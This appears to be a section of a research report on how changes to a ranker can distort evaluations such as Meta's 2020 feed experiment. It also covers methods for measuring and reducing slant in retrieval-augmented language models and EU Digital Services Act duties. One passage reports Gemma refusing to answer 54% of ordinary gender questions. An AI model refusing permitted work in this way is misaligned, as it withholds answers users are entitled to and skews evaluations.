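An evaluation can also go wrong when the ranker changes partway through. The best-documented case is the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram mentioned earlier, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). Academics worked on it with researchers at Meta, which owns both services. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users in the United States took part. From 24 September to 23 December, around the presidential election, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first while a control group kept the usual algorithm. Participants also answered up to five surveys.

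People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both services. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while their exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half, according to Iyer (2023) in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed, and posts from the other political side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Yet the researchers found no significant effect on political polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

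Facebook's algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. But around the start of November, Meta had introduced 63 temporary changes to the algorithm, which employees called "break glass" measures, to limit misinformation about the election. The control group therefore didn't see the usual feed for much of the experiment, so the result doesn't show that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from unreliable news.

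A leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write describes 12 of the 63 measures. The public doesn't know what the others did. Some of the 12 reduced the reach of low-quality publishers or of users who repeatedly posted false stories. Another reduced the reach of posts containing keywords about voter fraud. Facebook withdrew the keyword measure on 30 November and several others in December, so the control feed changed again before the experiment ended.

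Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised the problem in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter to the journal Science. In a separate set of Facebook data, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021. They concluded that the temporary changes may account for a considerable part of the 40.9% difference.

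To estimate the measures' effect roughly, suppose that 10% of the chronological feed was untrustworthy, so the algorithmic feed's share was 5.9%. If the measures had cut that share by 24% throughout the experiment, the usual algorithm would have shown 7.8%, which is 22% less than the chronological feed. But the measures could have applied for only about 51 of the 91 days, which makes the difference about 32%. On these assumptions, the usual algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but by a smaller margin.

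The calculation combines two different definitions of an untrustworthy source and assumes that the measures caused the whole 24% drop. They may not have, because the drop lasted until March, although Facebook had withdrawn several of the known measures by December and restored some of them only after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. But if election misinformation surged during these months, the measures' effect may have been larger than the drop.

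### The reply, and what remains of the results

Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stood by their methods and results and pointed out that they had warned against the simpler conclusions Meta drew. Their article did state that the results might have differed under another ranking system, but readers couldn't learn from this general warning that the ranking had changed during the study. *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, a later paper in the wider debate, objects that none of the project's original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

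Researchers also disagree about Meta's influence on the studies. Princeton SPIA says in *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) that Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and that the academic lead authors had the final say over what they published. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) reject a separate charge that Meta controlled how researchers coded their variables, but they agree that companies have too much power over data access.

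The temporary measures don't undermine the random assignment. Both groups lived through the same election, so the experiment is still a fair comparison between a chronological feed and the algorithm Facebook ran in those months. The finding that people spent less time on the chronological feed is still valid, as is the finding of no detectable effect on attitudes in that comparison.

The dispute does affect any claim about how much untrustworthy news Facebook's algorithm shows in normal times. It also leaves less certain whether the result on attitudes would hold with the normal algorithm, because the measures could have raised or lowered the algorithm's effect. They probably widened the gap in untrustworthy news between the two feeds, and even the wider gap had no detectable effect on attitudes. But they also reduced hateful and inflammatory posts in the algorithmic feed. If the normal algorithm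 polarizes people through such posts, switching it off at another time might have had an effect that this experiment couldn't detect.

Other limits would apply even if Meta had changed nothing. Three months may be too short, and people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds the algorithm had shaped. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that the assumptions behind randomized trials can easily fail on social media, especially for effects on society as a whole. Munger, a political scientist who trusted the studies' technical quality, pointed out that TikTok had transformed social media in the 32 months before the studies appeared. The later experiment on X also suggests that a study that switches an algorithm off can miss effects the algorithm has already had.

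Two related experiments, one removing reshared posts and the other reducing posts from like-minded sources, also found no measurable effect on polarization. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems because both took place on Facebook during the same election, so anything unusual about Facebook's ranking in those months could have affected all three experiments.

Guess and colleagues preregistered their experiment, committing to its design in advance, but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows it is being studied could improve its algorithm for the study. They don't accuse Meta of doing this.

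None of the AI studies described here reports an evaluation distorted by a change of ranker, so the danger for AI systems is so far inferred by analogy. But the conditions for it exist. Kirsten and colleagues found that most of the pages behind Google's AI Overviews changed within about two months. If a developer tested one search agent in January and its successor in March, an apparent improvement could come from a change in the search service. Testing both agents in the same weeks would make the comparison fair, but as with Facebook, the result might not hold once the ranker changed.

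## How slant from selection can be measured and reduced

Keeping the ranker fixed makes an evaluation easier to interpret, but a fixed ranker can still slant every answer. To measure that slant, a developer has to change the ranker and keep everything else the same.

### Changing only the selection rule

The test for steering described earlier measures slant from selection by comparing a model's answers under two selection rules, such as the current ranker and a possible replacement. The developer must first save a copy of the candidate pool for each question, since web pages change. If the model is an agent, the test compares its actions, such as which product it buys.

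Comparing two rankers reliably can take hundreds of runs. Suppose a model concludes that a minimum wage rise costs jobs in 120 of 200 runs with one ranker and 100 of 200 with the other. The difference is 10 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 20. It is usually better to spread the runs over many questions, because repeating one question doesn't measure the difference on others.

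Search agents complicate the test because they write new queries after reading the first results. Replaying the same queries under both rules measures the effect of the results alone. Letting the agent write its own queries measures the full effect, including any change in its later queries.

Smaller changes help to locate the cause of a difference.

| Change | What it isolates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
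| Reverse the order of the same documents | The effect of position | Misses the effect of documents left out |
| Remove one document | That document's effect within this set | Misses the influence of a document that has a near-copy in the set |
| Draw documents at random from the relevant pool | The effect of the ranker's choices among relevant documents | Random documents may be worse as well as less slanted |
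| Use a second, independent retriever | Whether the conclusion depends on one retriever | Both may miss the same documents |

A random draw needs a definition of relevance that doesn't come from the ranker under test, which a person or a separate model could provide. If the developer draws from that ranker's top 50, any slant there carries over into the comparison. Using 100 different random draws once each is better than using one draw 100 times, because a single set of ten can be lopsided by chance.

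### Measuring the influence of each position

Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues ran a detailed test of this kind on four small open models in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (May 2026). They divided their documents into two groups, either liberal and conservative statements or biographies of men and women. For each of five places in the prompt, they set the probability of drawing from each group to one of three settings. They ran the resulting 243 combinations on about 200 questions.

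They then fitted the formula

R = Σ w_p × E_p + b

where R is the slant of the answers from −1 to 1, E_p is the average slant of the documents in place p, w_p is the influence of that place, and b is the slant that remains when the documents in every place balance. It extends the formula of Kim and colleagues, who showed their models only one document at a time.

The formula predicted combinations it had not been fitted to, with average errors of 0.03 to 0.08 on political questions. It worked less well for Gemma 2 with five biographies, where it explained only about 40% of the variation. On political questions, Llama 3.1 and Gemma relied most on the first documents, while Qwen 2.5 relied about equally on documents in every position. A developer who replaces the reader model therefore has to measure the weights again.

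### Keeping a record of rejected documents

A developer can run these tests on past answers only if it has a record of the documents the ranker chose from. In the earlier example of an answer with accurate citations, the decisive study was ranked twelfth and the model saw ten documents. A log of only those ten would omit the study, while a log of the top 200 candidates would let an auditor find it, move it into the shown set and run the question again.

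For each candidate document, the log should include its score, its rank at each stage and, if a filter removed it, the rule that the filter applied. The auditor also needs the exact query, the versions of the index, ranker and reader model, the documents shown, in order, and the final answer. The log for an agent should also list which documents the agent opened. If the ranker uses randomness, the log has to include each document's probability of being shown.

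Recording the candidates for each search takes little storage. An identifier and a score take about 16 bytes, so 200 candidates for each of a million searches need about 3.2 gigabytes. Saved copies of the documents take more space, but one copy can serve many searches. A developer who buys results from an outside search service can't record everything that service rejected, but could request 50 results, record them all, and show the model ten.

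Even a log of 200 candidates leaves out documents that the retriever scored too low. Adding a small random sample from the rest of the index would help reveal what the log misses.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

Inverse propensity weighting divides each observation by the probability of observing it. The correction for click position described earlier is one example, and the estimate of problem cases in filtered records is another. Applied to retrieved documents, it estimates an average over the whole pool:

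estimated average = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/pᵢ, summed over the documents shown

where N is the number of documents in the pool, yᵢ is 1 if document i supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't, and pᵢ is the probability that the ranker shows it.

Suppose 40% of the documents in a pool support a claim and the rest oppose it, but the ranker is twice as likely to pick a given supporting document as a given opposing one. Over many searches, about 57 of every 100 documents it shows will support the claim. Counting each of the 43 opposing documents twice gives 57/(57 + 86), or about 40%, the true share in the pool.

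The estimate becomes unstable when the ranker rarely shows a document. If p is the chance that the ranker shows a document, the variance of that document's contribution is proportional to (1 − p)/p, which is 1 when p is 0.5 but 99 when p is 0.01. If a study has a 1% chance of being shown in each search, each appearance gets a weight of 100. Over 100 searches, there is a 37% chance that the study never appears, and a 26% chance that it appears at least twice and gets at least double its proper weight. Capping the weight at 20 makes the estimate steadier, but the study then gets only a fifth of its proper weight on average.

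A more basic problem is that most rankers always return the same ten documents for a query. As with clicks, weighting cannot correct for documents that never appear.

### Showing some documents at random

Randomized exploration gives lower-ranked documents some chance of appearing. For example, in 10% of searches, a system could fill the last of ten places with a random document from the next 90 candidates. Each of the 90 would have about a 0.11% chance of appearing in a given search, and a weight of 900, the inverse of that chance. After 1,000 searches, about a third of them would still not have appeared. More exploration would give steadier estimates but put weaker documents into more answers.

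A search engine for people has to show users the randomized results, even if they are worse, because it learns only from results that people see. When a language model reads the results instead, the developer can run the randomized version in the background, record the answer and send the user the ordinary one. This takes extra computation but doesn't make any user's answer worse.

Exploration mainly provides data about the ranker. It doesn't remove slant by itself, at least when it stays near the top of the list. Kim and colleagues found that picking at random from a retriever's top few documents left the answers as slanted as before.

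### Avoiding near-copies

Maximal marginal relevance, which the computer scientists Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed in 1998, addresses repetition. It picks the most relevant document first. After that, it repeatedly picks the document with the highest value of

λ × (similarity to the query) − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity to any document already picked)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance matters compared with novelty.

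Suppose an op-ed on the minimum wage has a relevance of 0.90, a near-copy has 0.89 and a research summary has 0.80. Ranking by relevance alone puts the op-ed and its copy in the first two places. If λ is 0.7, each remaining document scores 0.7 times its relevance minus 0.3 times its similarity to the op-ed. The copy's similarity is 0.98, so it scores 0.7 × 0.89 − 0.3 × 0.98 ≈ 0.33. The summary's similarity is 0.60, so it scores 0.7 × 0.80 − 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.38 and takes second place.

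This helps a reader model that would otherwise count the copy as separate evidence. But the formula penalises similar text, and documents on the same side can have very different wording. A second op-ed that also predicts job losses, with a relevance of 0.80 and a similarity of only 0.50 to the first, would score 0.41 and rank above the summary. The formula can also penalise real confirmation, since two independent studies of the same question may use nearly the same language.

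### Setting quotas for each side

In stance-balanced retrieval, a classifier labels each document by the position it supports, and the system takes the same number from each side, such as the five most relevant. A similar rule worked for people in the voting experiments, where only alternating the results between the candidates prevented a shift in opinion.

A model's answers can be slanted even when the collection has equal numbers of documents from each side. In the political tests by Zhao and colleagues, the collection was exactly balanced and the retriever leaned only slightly liberal (−0.12). With five documents, the four models' answers still had slants of −0.14 to −0.42, because the models' own leanings also affected the answers.

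Classifier errors can also leave the results unbalanced despite quotas, especially when one side is small. Suppose 90 of 100 candidates support a claim and 10 oppose it, and the classifier mislabels 10% of each group. It will label 18 documents as opposing, but nine of those support the claim. If the system picks five documents with each label, about seven of the ten will support the claim.

### Reranking for balanced answers

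Zhao and colleagues aimed for balance in the answers instead of in the documents. Their method, called FARO, gives each candidate a separate score for each place p in the prompt:

adjusted score = relevance − c × w_p × a

where a is +1 for a conservative document and −1 for a liberal one, w_p is the influence of the place as before, and c sets the direction and strength of the correction.

Suppose a model leans liberal, c is −0.1, and the first and second places have weights of 0.5 and 0.2. Two liberal documents have relevance scores of 0.90 and 0.85, and a conservative one has 0.82. By relevance alone, the liberal documents fill both places. After the adjustment, the highest total comes from putting the conservative document first, where it scores 0.87, and the more relevant liberal one second, where it scores 0.88. FARO finds the highest total for every question at each of 81 values of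 c, and predicts the average slant of the answers for each value. It keeps the most relevant selection whose predicted slant is within 0.1 of zero.

The table shows the slant of the answers with five documents. Negative numbers mean a slant towards liberal views or towards men.

| Model | Politics: ordinary retrieval | Politics: FARO | Gender: ordinary retrieval | Gender: FARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
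| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.25 | +0.04 | −0.66 | −0.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 | −0.13 | −0.42 | −0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.37 | +0.08 | −0.50 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.42 | −0.04 | −0.48 | −0.09 |

The researchers also tested two and three documents. The measured slant ended within 0.1 of zero in 17 of the 24 combinations of model, subject and number of documents. The chosen documents scored between 0.81 and 1.00 for relevance, where 1 is the most relevant of 20 candidates and 0 is the least. That score is the retriever's own measure of similarity, so it doesn't show whether the answers were as good as before.

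FARO barely affected Gemma on politics. It kept the most relevant documents, apparently because the formula wrongly predicted that their slant was already within the limit. On gender, roughly three-quarters of the biographies were about men, so there were fewer relevant documents for correcting the slant.

Refusals make some of these numbers hard to interpret. With ordinary retrieval of five biographies, Gemma refused to choose on 54% of the gender questions. Each refusal counts as zero, so the table shows a slant of −0.42, but the slant was about −0.90 on the questions Gemma answered. The results for FARO don't include refusal rates, so Gemma's improvement could come partly from refusing more often. Developers should report the share of questions answered alongside the slant, and measure completeness separately when debiasing shortens answers.

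### Correcting the retriever's scores

Another option is to retrain the retriever to have a slant opposite to the reader model's. Kim and colleagues found that this did little harm to ordinary search quality. The original retriever scored 0.526 on a standard set of search tasks, and the versions that balanced the models on political questions scored between 0.481 and 0.526. However, the researchers could not tell in advance how far to retrain, so a developer would need to test the retriever on questions and documents resembling the real ones. A retriever balanced on politics could also still be slanted on gender.

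Wang and colleagues attribute source bias to the predictability of machine-written text, and they correct the retriever's scores without changing the retriever. They estimate from a small sample how much perplexity affects the score, then subtract that effect from each new document's score. They report that the correction reduces source bias in six retrievers and carries over to other subjects and other language models.

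This success doesn't confirm their explanation, because the correction cancels the average gap between human and machine versions in the sample, whatever caused it. If predictability is not the cause, the correction will also lower the rank of clear, simply worded human documents for no good reason.

### Telling the reader how its evidence was selected

In the earlier example of a ranker that favours one side by a factor of 2, a reader that knew the factor reached the right conclusion from the slanted documents. A developer could try giving a language model similar information by stating in the prompt how many relevant documents there were and how strongly the ranker favours each side. A general warning that results may be biased would be much less useful, because it doesn't include the direction of the bias.

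None of the studies described here gave a model an accurate description of a real ranker and then measured the model's conclusions. The closest evidence comes from warnings about specific problems. The hint to consider hidden numbers helped most of Enke's participants, and the warning about unsupported claims improved the decisions of the models that Hu and colleagues tested. But models sometimes ignore a flaw in their evidence when they answer, even though they recognise it when asked about it, so describing the ranker might have little effect.

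Telling the model what the pool contains may work better than telling it that the ranker favours one side by a factor of 2. To know that factor, the developer must already have measured how many documents each side has, so the prompt could give that measurement instead, for example that 20 of 50 randomly drawn relevant documents found job losses. The model would no longer need to work backwards from a slanted sample, though it might still give the count too much or too little weight.

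### When equal shares mislead

The main objection to all these remedies is that balance must be judged against some reference, and equal shares can misrepresent a question that the evidence has settled. If 97 of 100 sound studies agree, a set of results split evenly between the two sides makes the question look open.

A quota for each side of a claim hides how many of the available documents support it. In the earlier example, a document supports a claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, if 60 of 100 randomly drawn documents support the claim, they multiply the odds that it is true by 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000. A rule that always shows 50 on each side produces the same count whether the claim is true or false, so the reader can learn from the quality of the documents but not from their number.

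Zhao and colleagues accept this limit. They chose questions without a single correct answer and state that equal shares are "not a general requirement" for other questions. For a question with a known answer, a developer can use accuracy as the standard instead of balance.

The minimum wage debate falls between these cases, and the choice of reference can reverse the correction needed. For example, six of the ten documents in the set shown earlier report job losses, and this share can be compared with figures from the two research reviews.

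| Reference | Documents that should report job losses | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers on each side | 5 of 10 | Replace one of the six |
| Estimates below zero (79%) | 8 of 10 | Add two |
| Estimates below zero and statistically significant (54%) | 5 of 10 | Replace one of the six |
| Typical size of the effect | No fixed number | Choose studies with typical estimates |

One good reply to the objection is to balance the search but not the results shown. The system searches equally hard for evidence on both sides, for instance by following an instruction to seek counter-evidence, and then shows what it finds in proportion. If a thorough search finds three sound studies against a claim and 97 for it, the system should give the model both numbers. This avoids false balance without letting the wording of one query determine the result.

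Proportions are also a flawed reference, because a pool can be lopsided for reasons unrelated to the truth. One side may publish more, as the progressive networks did in the election audit. Weighting documents by quality or by expert agreement reduces this problem, but someone has to judge quality, and experts can change their minds. Developers have to choose some reference, but they can publish it and report how the measured slant changes under another.

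### Duties under EU law

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the law on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT must comply with these duties from January 2027. They already apply to Google's search engine, which was among the first services the Commission designated (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*).

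The rules on explaining recommendations fit AI search least well. Article 27 requires a service to state the main criteria behind its recommendations and why some count more than others. In the text published by the Council of the EU, this article covers online platforms and doesn't mention search engines, so it probably doesn't bind ChatGPT. Article 38, as worded in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires very large search engines that use recommender systems to offer an option without profiling, the use of personal data to predict a user's interests. That option would not remove a slant that comes from the query or is the same for everyone.

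Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act go further by requiring the largest services to assess and reduce risks to elections, public health and fundamental rights, among others. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that this duty covers how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, including the effect on media pluralism. Independent auditors must check compliance every year, although the companies choose them. The law sets no numerical target for balance, so OpenAI will have to decide what to compare its sources with.

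Article 40 could give outsiders the data that audits of AI search have lacked. Officially vetted researchers can request internal data to study these risks, and other qualifying researchers can get data already public on the service. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites.

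A company can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would expose trade secrets or create security problems. It must then propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. Article 40 doesn't itself require a company to record the documents its ranker rejected, so the data most useful to researchers may not exist.

How much of ChatGPT the designation covers is also unclear. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, writes that it covers the retrieval function but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine find no such separation in the decision and suggest that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. On Stan's narrower reading, OpenAI could assess which pages ChatGPT retrieves without assessing which of their claims its answers repeat.

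Many other retrieval systems fall outside these rules. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites", which excludes a company's assistant that searches only internal files. The definition also excludes an agent that retrieves only its own records or tools, even if its ranker strongly affects what it does.
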